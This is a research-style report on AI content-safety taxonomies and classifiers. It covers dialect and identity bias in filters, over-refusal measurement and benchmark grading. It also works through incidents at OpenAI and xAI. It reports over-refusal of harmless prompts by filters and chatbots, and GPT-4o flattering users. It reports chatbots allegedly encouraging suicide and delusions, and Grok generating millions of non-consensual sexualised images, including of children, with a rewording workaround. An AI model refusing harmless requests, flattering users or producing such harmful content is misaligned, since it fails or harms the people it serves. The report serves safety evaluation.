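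Some methods that improve the labels make the work harder on annotators. When developers send caste insults to Dalit annotators, for example, the people most hurt by the insults read the most of them. Developers can limit the strain by using models to remove the obvious cases, capping the hours anyone spends on one category and paying by the hour, so that annotators don't lose money when they take a break. They should also let annotators skip an item without giving a reason. Skipped items need their own label, because the annotators who couldn't bear to look at them may have been the most likely to mark them unsafe.

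## Training filters and scoring models

Developers use labelled data to train the chatbot, to train filters that check its input and output, and to test both. A wrong label or a missing category can therefore cause errors in all three uses.

### Three uses of one label

In the previous section's example, a chatbot joked that an applicant with a Dalit surname would rather clean the toilets. If annotators mark the joke unsafe, the developer can use it to train the chatbot, but also needs a better reply to the same request, such as one that discusses the applicant's experience. The developer then adjusts the model to make the better reply more likely. To train a filter, the developer needs the joke, its label and some similar but harmless text, such as an explanation of caste discrimination. To test a new model, the developer keeps similar requests out of the training data and counts how many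 of the model's replies to them break the rule.

If such jokes are mislabeled, the chatbot and the filter could both learn to accept them, and the test would count that as a success.

*Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes open tools from IBM that start from one written policy. For each risk, the policy lists what a reply may and may not contain and how the chatbot should decline. Developers can use the policy to generate training examples, test a product before release and check replies while it runs. Each policy has a version number, so developers can see which datasets follow an older definition. They often have to generate examples because public data is scarce. One public dataset has fewer than ten examples on child safety, and data on how a company's chatbot should discuss competitors is hard to find.

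### Fixed categories and policies read at run time

In 2023, Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern for most safety classifiers. It reads a message together with a list of hazards, then answers "safe" or "unsafe" and names the categories violated. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can swap the list. But Meta trained Llama Guard on examples labelled under its own categories, so it probably works best on those. Smaller classifiers often can't accept a new list because they produce one score for each of a fixed set of categories.

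Newer models can classify content using the developer's own rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models that apply a written policy each time they classify a message. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) presents an NVIDIA moderator that classifies both text and images. It has a built-in taxonomy but also accepts a custom policy.

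| Change to the taxonomy | Classifier with fixed categories | Classifier that reads the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Add immigration status to the hate rule | Relabel the affected examples and retrain | Edit one sentence |
| Split specialised advice into health, law and finance | Relabel the whole category and retrain | Write three definitions |
| Enforce one category more strictly | Lower its threshold | Reword the rule, or lower the threshold if the model gives a score |

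Tan and colleagues can retrain Singapore's LionGuard 2 in under two minutes, so relabelling is likely to take most of the time. With either kind of classifier, the developer also has to relabel the test examples, or the filter will score lower for following the new rule.

Labelling text by reading a policy is still less reliable than it sounds. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models applied several policies at once and had to get every label right. The larger safeguard model succeeded on 46.3% of the texts, GPT-5 on 43.2% and OpenAI's internal classifier on 52.2%. Under this harsh scoring, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only 47% of the time, assuming independent errors.

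OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reasons about a policy, and that this reasoning is slow and takes a lot of compute. Internally, it uses smaller, faster models to choose which content its reasoning model examines. A developer might use a model that reads the policy at run time for a new category, then train a dedicated classifier once there are enough labeled examples.

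Singh and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.85 for NVIDIA's moderator on custom policies, compared with 0.83 for the best rival. Making it explain its reasoning did not raise the average. Performance in English may also be a poor guide to performance in other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) reports that the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 97.26 out of 100 in English, but warns that such scores do not carry over to African languages. Rewriting a policy does not improve the model's command of those languages.

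### How one dialect can bear the extra blocking

Most filters give each message a score and flag those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages violate the policy, and the filter catches 90% of the violations but wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 messages. It flags 90 + 495 = 585 messages, of which only 90, or about 15%, are violations.

Now suppose a fifth of the messages are in one dialect, and the filter's false-flag rate for that dialect is 10%. Violations are equally common in both groups, and the filter still catches 90% of violations.

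| Writers | Violations caught | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect speakers | 18 of 20 | 198 of 1,980 (10%) | 8% |
| Everyone else | 72 of 80 | 396 of 7,920 (5%) | 15% |
| All | 90 of 100 | 594 of 9,900 (6%) | 13% |

The filter now wrongly flags 99 more messages, all written by dialect speakers. These speakers send a fifth of the messages but receive a third of the false flags. The filter catches no more abuse than before. The overall false-flag rate rises only from 5% to 6%, so a manager could easily miss the change.

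In *How AI Fails* (2025), a toxicity model wrongly flagged African American English more often than standard English at almost every threshold, so no single threshold would have solved the problem. Raising the threshold for everyone would reduce false flags but let more violations through. A separate threshold for the dialect would require a company to guess who speaks it, and could leave those speakers less protected, since abuse aimed at them may be in the same dialect. The filter has to get better at telling harmful messages in the dialect from harmless ones.

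### Measured gaps by dialect and identity

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested text filters for image generators. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite each of 4,616 prompts in standard American English into five other varieties of English. The table shows results for the open-source filter NSFW-T and OpenAI's moderation service.

| Variety of English | Harmless prompts NSFW-T flagged | Harmful prompts OpenAI's service flagged |
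|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T blocked far more harmless requests in African American and Chicano English, while OpenAI's service missed somewhat more harmful ones in most dialects. To check whether any unusual spelling would have the same effect, the researchers added random typos that changed the text's numerical representation by about as much as the dialect did. The typos hardly changed how often NSFW-T blocked harmless requests. But no native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts, so the figures may partly reflect how GPT-5.4 renders the dialects rather than how people speak them.

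The researchers then retrained a filter of the same design. When they trained it only on standard English, its false-flag rates for the dialects differed from the standard English rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. Training on equal amounts of each variety eliminated the gap, and even 1% dialect data reduced it to less than 0.2 points. Real dialects will probably need more data than that, because the test seems to have been easy. The retrained filters were almost perfectly accurate, the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, and the same model wrote the dialect text for both training and testing.

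Words that name a group can also trigger a filter. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three filters on web sentences that an older filter had already flagged. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of those mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%. This selection of sentences makes the rates much higher than they would be on ordinary text.

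Llama Guard's largest gap was for Central Americans. It flagged 95.9% of sentences about them, compared with 26.2% for other regions. But 99.3% of the Central American sentences contained a term from a list of sexual vocabulary, so much of the gap may be due to the kind of pages sampled. Two students reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those the three filters flagged. But they were deciding whether to remove text from training data, and might have been stricter about what a chatbot may say.

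A chatbot's own refusals can also vary with the group a prompt mentions. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos.

### Why false flags alone can mislead

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems in 11 languages. It measured how often each system flagged harmless text that looked hateful, such as a post quoting hate speech to condemn it, and how often each missed hateful statements that contained no slurs or swearing.

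The larger of two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged 26.2% of the harmless English cases and 19.9% of those in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. It flagged less in Hindi mainly because it was worse at interpreting the language, and it missed 77.1% of the hateful Hindi statements, compared with 8.6% of the English ones.

A larger model did not solve this. A filter that guessed at random would score a hateful case above a harmless one 50% of the time. The small Qwen3Guard did so 65% of the time on average across nine languages, and the larger one 81%. In Arabic the figure rose only from 55% to 59%, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 54%. Developers built these filters to judge requests to chatbots, so the test doesn't show how well they do that job. The researchers also have links to a company that builds safety systems, but they used public test sets and open models, so others can repeat the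 work.

Small tests exaggerate gaps between groups. If a filter has the same 10% error rate in ten languages, a test with 100 cases in each will show, on average, a 9.2-point gap between the best and worst languages. With 400 cases in each, the average gap is still 4.6 points. Sabadin and colleagues recommend publishing the gap expected by chance beside the observed one. They calculate that a test needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting a language with an error rate 10 points higher, and about 800 for a 5-point difference.

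A developer that checks its threshold only in English may miss such gaps. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) warns that speakers of languages with little training data then get less reliable decisions without any sign that something is wrong.

### Setting strictness by severity

Even a filter that works equally well for everyone can be too strict for one product and too lax for another. A homework helper for children should probably block crude insults that a forum for adult gamers would allow. An ordinary filter's score mostly estimates how likely a text is to be harmful rather than how severe the harm would be, so raising the threshold to make the filter more lenient could let through a disguised request for a poison and still block an obvious insult.

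Ding and colleagues designed FlexGuard to score severity from 0 to 100. They tested it under three regimes on their benchmark, which has five severity levels.

| Regime | Levels it blocks | Default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Low, moderate, high and extreme | 20 |
| Moderate | Moderate, high and extreme | 40 |
| Loose | High and extreme | 60 |

The first two regimes therefore block a message that scores 45, and the third allows it. FlexGuard also assigns a category, so a developer could use the strict threshold for sexual content and the loose one for insults.

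The next table gives F1 scores for users' prompts, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last row is calculated from the benchmark's mix of severity levels.

| Filter | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, thresholds tuned on examples | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| FlexGuard, default thresholds | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5, given written rules | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
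| Llama Guard 3 | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

Qwen3Guard's scores drop under the loose regime partly because only a quarter of the items count as unsafe, compared with half under the strict regime, and F1 tends to fall as unsafe items become rarer. The drop is therefore weaker evidence than Ding and colleagues suggest that Qwen3Guard handles changes in strictness poorly. Comparing it with FlexGuard under the same regime is fairer. FlexGuard's lead grows from 1 point under the strict regime to 11 under the loose one, so scoring severity does seem to help when a developer wants to block only the worst content. The results cover only English.

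### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate grades whole chatbots. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, evaluator models flag responses that break AILuminate's rules, and the grade depends on the percentage flagged. Four of the five grades depend on how the chatbot compares with a reference based on two openly available systems. The last column below is based on a hypothetical reference that gives 240 violating responses to the 12,000 prompts, a rate of 2%.

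| Grade | Rule | Violations in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of responses | Fewer than 12 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 12 to 119 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | 361 to 720 |
| Poor | More than 3 times | Over 720 |

Buyers can use a relative grade to see whether a chatbot is safer than a familiar one, but "Very Good" can cover a tenfold range of violation rates. The overall grade counts a defamatory sentence and instructions for a weapon as one violation each. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, which helps buyers who care most about one of them. With 1,000 prompts per hazard, a rate under 0.1% means no violations.

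Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that several leading models earned safety grades of "Very Good" or "Good" in ordinary use, but every model tested was less safe when testers used jailbreaks. A chatbot's grade in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to someone determined to misuse it.

### What developers report by category

Developers publish their own results in system cards and technical reports. OpenAI's 2025 report on gpt-oss-safeguard shows how often the models reply safely in each category when people use them as chatbots, a use the company advises against. On a test of realistic conversations, the larger model's replies were safe 94.5% of the time for sexual content about minors, 83.1% for self-harm instructions and 67.4% for non-violent crime. OpenAI added this harder test because recent models scored close to 100% on the old one.

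The report does not weight replies by severity. It puts threatening hate and non-violent hate in separate categories, but within any category, an answer that could kill someone counts the same as a milder one. The results also don't show which groups the hateful replies attacked. A separate multiple-choice test covers bias, but it has the usual weaknesses of such tests.

OpenAI's 2026 system cards include the tests for teenagers and for users' names described earlier, but both concern the person asking. A developer could learn whom the answers harm by tagging each test prompt with the group it mentions and publishing the violation rate for each group. This adds little work if the sampling plan already specifies the group, as Google DeepMind's did in STAR.

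### Over-refusal beside the violation rate

AILuminate's public prompts include no harmless ones, so they can't be used to measure over-refusal. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues found that the four other test sets they used also lacked harmless prompts, and had to add 600 to measure false alarms.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, reports both kinds of error for models acting as filters on seven public test sets, in which about half the items are harmful. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo 2 wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. The better filter depends on how common violations are and how much worse a miss is than a false flag. Hu combines these in a formula:

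> cost = (share harmless × false-flag rate) + (share harmful × miss rate × cost of one miss)

If 1% of messages are harmful, Hu's error rates give these costs, measured in false flags per 100 messages:

| Model | One miss is as bad as 10 false flags | One miss is as bad as 100 false flags |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 15 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85 | 92 |

OLMo is the better choice if a miss is no worse than about 19 false flags, and Qwen is better if a miss is worse than that. A company could reasonably use OLMo for insults and Qwen for threats. These are small, older models, and error rates on a company's own messages may differ, but the company can repeat the calculation with its own figures.

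A filter can let users down even if it rarely misses harmful questions or blocks harmless ones. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma each blocked over 98% of harmful medical questions, while Llama Guard blocked 6.4% of the harmless ones and ShieldGemma 1.3%. But a blocked question never reaches the chatbot, so the patient gets a bare rejection, when the chatbot might have refused and told them where to get help. Developers should therefore publish, for every category, the violation rate, the over-refusal rate on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and some measure of how helpful the refusals are.

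### A harm missing from both training and testing

If a developer uses the same taxonomy for training and testing, a harm the taxonomy leaves out will be missing from both. The developer could then publish excellent scores for a product that handles that harm badly.

*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) used Meta's Llama Guard filters to classify 669,280 prompts asking for false stories. The first two generations typically flagged under 10% of them. The third flagged far more, mainly because Meta had added a category for defamation. Many prompts for false stories about public health still passed because no category covered them.

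Using the same taxonomy for training and testing can also inflate a filter's scores on harms that the taxonomy includes. FlexGuard's creators trained it with the same categories and scoring rules that they used for their benchmark. It beat BingoGuard by an average of 7.6 points on that benchmark's prompts, but was 0.3 points behind on five public test sets. Part of its lead is probably real, because the public tests don't vary the strictness. Even so, buyers should give more weight to tests that the developer did not design.

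Testing a filter with another organisation's categories is therefore useful, but a miss can have more than one cause. It may mean that the filter failed to recognise a harm and needs better training, or that its developer never meant to block that harm and would need to add a rule. Users are unprotected in both cases. In Hu's study, ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items, largely because its policy covers only four types of harm. The same filter caught nearly all the harmful medical questions.

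To compare scores by category, testers have to map one list of categories onto another, which loses information. In the seven-category list of da Cruz Filho and colleagues, one label can mean adult sexual content, sex crimes or child sexual abuse, which differ greatly in severity. Tan and colleagues reduced every filter's labels to six shared harms and ignored predictions outside them, including those about medical advice. Under that rule, a filter gets no credit for catching the advice to take methotrexate daily. Testers should report how many items their mapping leaves out and score those items separately.

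Developers can also run two filters with different taxonomies and read the messages on which they disagree. Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement between filters and found a kappa of 0.60 between Qwen3Guard and a research filter called MD-Judge, but only 0.30 and 0.34 between Llama Guard and those two. On sentences that no older filter had flagged, about 69% of Llama Guard's flags concerned privacy or intellectual property, while 75% of MD-Judge's concerned toxic or demeaning language. Such disagreements could reveal harms that one filter's developer had overlooked.

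None of these checks will find a harm that every list omits. A developer that borrowed categories from all 17 taxonomies in Egal and Taskin's study would still have no test for a child who discloses abuse. To find such gaps, the developer could show child-protection workers a few hundred ordinary conversations and ask what worries them before showing them any list of categories.

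## Revising the taxonomy after people are harmed

If nobody notices a gap in the taxonomy before release, the developer usually hears about it from people the product has hurt, or from their lawyers. The staff who maintain the taxonomy then have to find out whether it was wrong or the company failed to act on a correct one.

### How reports reach the developer

User complaints often arrive first, but people complain only about harm they notice. The developer's monitoring covers far more conversations, but its filters detect only categories already in the taxonomy. Journalists and outside researchers find some of the harms that both miss, as Reuters did with Meta's chatbot standards.

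Public databases then collect the press reports. The MIT tracker rates such incidents for severity. *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, explains why the monitor counts the case as an incident. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, so a developer should treat it as a lead and read the reports it is based on.

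Lawsuits come late, but they can include long extracts from conversations, which help staff see where an answer went wrong. Each lawsuit gives one side's account, and most concern deaths or serious injuries. A company's lawyers may also restrict who can read the details while a case is open, so the people who write the definitions could know less about the worst incidents than about minor ones.

### A missing category, a wrong rating or a failure to act

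To diagnose the fault, a developer can remove the outcome from an incident record and ask several annotators to label the record under the current rules.

| What the annotators do | Likely fault | Main repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the conversation safe, or find no category for it | A category is missing or too narrow | Write a definition, collect prompts, relabel and retrain |
| Choose a category whose rating is far too low for what happened | The severity or likelihood rating is wrong | Correct the rating and give the harm more staff and stricter filters |
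| Choose a category that already has a high rating | The company knew about the harm and did not prevent it | Fix the filter, the staffing or the release decision |

Suppose a patient dies after a chatbot tells her to take methotrexate daily instead of weekly. If the taxonomy covers medical advice but rates every dosing error as minor, as it would an upset stomach from too much vitamin C, the company needs to rate dangerous errors higher. If the error was already rated as severe and engineers had postponed the fix, adding a new category would not solve the problem.

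Companies have a reason to blame a missing category rather than a failure to act. Adding a category makes a good announcement and suggests nobody could have foreseen the harm, whereas a failure to act can usually be traced to somebody's decision.

### The events behind OpenAI's mental-health taxonomies

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It later acknowledged that this behaviour raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

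These events exposed a failure of safeguards and a gap in testing. OpenAI had tested for self-harm for years, so suicide was a known harm that its safeguards had failed to prevent. But its standard safety tests did not cover emotional reliance on the chatbot, or emergencies such as psychosis and mania in people who were not suicidal.

OpenAI started with measures that did not require new definitions. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, previewed the company's plans for the next 120 days, including parental controls within a month. OpenAI also planned to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and was testing this by the end of the month. After some users reacted strongly to the switching, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system switched models one message at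 a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). The system still had to recognise which messages were sensitive, so OpenAI still needed better definitions.

### What OpenAI changed in October 2025

On 3 October OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, and on 27 October it explained the work in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Staff map the types of harm, measure them, have outside experts review the definitions, change the model and product, and then measure again. They did this for three areas: psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; self-harm and suicide; and emotional reliance on AI.

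The resulting documents, which OpenAI calls taxonomies, describe the signs of a sensitive conversation and show what good and bad answers look like, so they also serve as annotation guidelines. Their categories depend on the user's condition, which most of the taxonomies in Egal and Taskin's study left out.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. An ordinary content filter would block neither his message nor a reply that simply agreed with him. In the model answer, ChatGPT acknowledges his fear, states that no aircraft can steal thoughts, suggests ways to calm down and encourages him to talk to a professional or someone he trusts. For emotional reliance, the taxonomy separates healthy use from signs that someone is attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, obligations or wellbeing.

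More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped, from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal answers, some rated the models' answers and others gave general advice. Clinicians could do more than one of these jobs, so some may have graded answers against a standard they helped to write.

| | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
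|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users who show possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages that show possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in unwanted answers in real traffic, compared with the August model | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in unwanted answers judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Answers that passed the automated test, August model | 27% | 77% | 50% |
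| Answers that passed the automated test, October model | 92% | 91% | 97% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% came to about 1.2 million people a week and 0.07% to about 560,000. Some people appear in more than one column. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

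The decimals make these shares look much more certain than they are. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of users without symptoms, those errors would make up most of a measured share of 0.07%. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods and definitions improve.

### How much the answers improved

All three methods showed an improvement, but its size varied. The failure rate fell by 89% in the automated test on psychosis and mania (from 73% to 8%), by 65% in real traffic, and by 39% in the clinicians' assessment. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than with the August version of GPT-5, which may explain part of the difference.

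The way OpenAI chose its test cases may explain more. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), staff built the automated tests around cases that existing models handled poorly. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester collects 100 conversations on which the old model failed, the new one will fail on only about ten, and the tester will report a 90% improvement even though the models are equally good. The real effect was probably weaker, since the August model passed 27% of the hardest set, but the automated figures probably still overstate the gain.

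The real-traffic figures avoid this bias but don't include a starting rate. A 65% fall could mean a drop from 20% of such answers to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%, which would leave very different numbers of people with bad answers.

Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. OpenAI calls this fair reliability. That agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54 if half the answers were undesirable, and about 0.23 to 0.39 if a quarter were. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues agreed even less. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that the worst answers became rarer, but much less confident about small differences between later models.

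### Evidence since the update

In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise a risk that becomes clear only from signs spread across ordinary messages over time. They cover self-harm and harm to other people, but not emotional reliance or delusions, which also tend to build up slowly. OpenAI's stricter limits for teenagers do cover emotional reliance.

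New lawsuits concern both the old category and the new ones. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In July 2026 a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had drawn him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations, and a case filed in 2026 may concern an older model, so the number of suits cannot show whether the update worked. Court records may eventually help if they show which version each person used and how it responded.

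Another October case involves a different part of the taxonomy. The parents of a woman with epilepsy who died earlier in 2026 allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her seizure medicine, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports. If the allegation is right, the mental-health categories would not have helped. AILuminate's rule on medical advice might not have helped either, because a dangerous schedule passes if it carries a disclaimer. Staff who check new lawsuits only for the kind of harm in the last scandal could miss such a case.

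### Grok and a harm that xAI had already banned

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. When a user replied to someone's picture and tagged Grok's account, it posted the altered image publicly. The victims included celebrities, politicians and ordinary users. Most were women, and some were children. One user turned a child's before-school selfie into a picture of her in a bikini, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

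In a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January. The account had posted 311,762 in the previous nine days. The rise followed Musk's post of a Grok picture showing him in a bikini. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and AI Forensics also sampled the images. CCDH's calculation appears in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

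| Counted by | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women, identified by two AI models, with a manual check of some | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | A random 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
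| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53%, of whom 81% appeared to be women |

CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Each sampled image represents about 230 images, so the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and errors in judging age from a picture add to the uncertainty. AI Forensics reported that 2% of its images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but that figure isn't comparable because the images didn't have to be sexual.

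All three methods identified sexual content but not whether the person shown was real or had consented. A picture of an invented woman in a swimsuit could count, and one victim could appear in many images. But if only a tenth of the Times's 1.8 million images showed a real woman who had not consented, that would be 180,000 images in nine days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

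### Why naming the harm was not enough

xAI's usage policy already prohibited sexualising children and depicting real people "in a pornographic manner". The best account of what went wrong comes from Canada's privacy regulator, in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). (PIPEDA is the country's privacy law for businesses.) Before the scandal, xAI had written a privacy assessment that mentioned realistic images made for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It rated the occasional creation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk, given its safeguards.

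xAI probably did not think such images were mild. The assessment reads more like a mistake about how many people would make them. One of its safeguards limited how many requests people could send without logging in, which makes sense against a few anonymous offenders but does little when thousands of logged-in users join a public craze. A low estimate of the number of offenders also hides the number of victims, which is part of severity.

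xAI's release decisions made that mistake more harmful. In July 2025 xAI introduced an image model that was better at preserving a person's face. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. xAI had not assessed Grok's public account separately, arguing that it processed no new kinds of data. The commissioner objected that the account posted its images where everyone in the thread could see them, while the app kept them private unless the user shared a link. A fake image does much more damage when the victim's friends and colleagues see it, so a change in how a product distributes images can justify a new rating even if the model stays the same.

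X made a similar omission in Europe. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) notes that none of the platform's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X would probably have struggled to enforce even a perfect taxonomy, since internal documents cited by Vergnolle suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

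### How xAI and X responded

The companies told the commissioner that they learned of the problem on 28 December and activated a crisis protocol that day. They searched for offending posts, suspended accounts and revised their internal policies. But xAI did not block the requests on Grok's public account until 8 January, when X also restricted image generation there to paying users. xAI says it extended the block to the other versions of Grok on 14 January. Eight days later, Conger and colleagues reported that the app and website still let users generate sexual content in private, and that the public account refused requests for bikinis but fulfilled requests for leotards.

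AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had dropped to nearly 10% by mid-January, so the restrictions had an effect. But they did not undo the earlier harm, and 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still made sexualised images after users told it that the people shown had not consented.

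In March 2026 X told the commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner replied that it was unclear what total had been halved. xAI had no reliable way to count harmful images made in its app, so it could not show whether its changes to the app had worked. X also updated its privacy assessment and wrote that the incident demonstrated the effectiveness of its response. That conclusion gives the company little reason to change the rating that failed, even though the incident involved millions of images.

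### What regulators have found so far

Canada's privacy commissioner found in June 2026 that both companies had broken the law by using people's images without valid consent and for an inappropriate purpose. The companies disagreed and argued that users were responsible for what they made. They refused to suspend the image generator but agreed to annual outside audits and a formal process for anticipating privacy problems. The commissioner considered the matter unresolved because the companies had not shown that the new safeguards worked. IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* explains that the office can't issue orders or fines and would have to go to court.

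Ofcom, Britain's regulator, opened its case on 12 January and had made no finding when it updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) in October. By then, X had fixed a fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom is now focusing on X's duties to assess and prevent illegal content, and could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that the law does not let Ofcom investigate the separate Grok app for generating illegal images.

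In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission announced that it would examine whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's features before adding them, which is the question most relevant to a taxonomy. The case was still open in early December. An EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people had just taken effect, though Vergnolle doubts that new rules will achieve more than vigorous enforcement of the old ones.

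Victims have also gone to court. Jess Asato, a British MP who had campaigned against AI-generated pornography, sued xAI in October to make it delete images of her and stop Grok from making more, according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026).

Reporting the same risk every year without reducing it is another sign of a failure to act. In a preliminary finding published on 3 December, the European Commission said that Meta had not properly assessed how severe or likely scam advertisements were, and that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through four annual assessments (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still contest the finding. Developers could check their own records for this pattern by listing every risk that has kept the same rating and safeguards for two years while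 complaints continued.

### What to relabel and test again

When a developer changes a category, it needs to recheck examples outside that category as well as those already in it. Suppose it adds immigration status to the hate rule. Replies such as "Immigrants are vermin" may be among the examples marked safe, and a filter trained on them will keep learning to allow them. If annotators read a random 1,000 of 100,000 safe examples and find 12 that break the new rule, the whole set probably contains between about 600 and 2,100. The developer can then use a model given the new rule to find likely violations, and have people check them. It also needs to add safe examples that resemble violations, such as a factual reply about immigration law.

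Each label should also keep the version number of the rule behind it, which IBM's numbered policies make easier.

After retraining, the developer should test every category again, including those it did not change. OpenAI's October 2025 update improved the scores for hate, threats and sexual content as well as mental health, but the score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. On a separate test of factual questions, the share of wrong answers rose from 49% to 52%. Both changes are small compared with the gains, but testing only the new categories would have missed them.

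### Why scores before and after a change aren't comparable

Adding a test can change a model's average score even if the model stays the same. In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and mental health and ran the August model on them. The table gives simple averages of the scores OpenAI published, where 1 is perfect.

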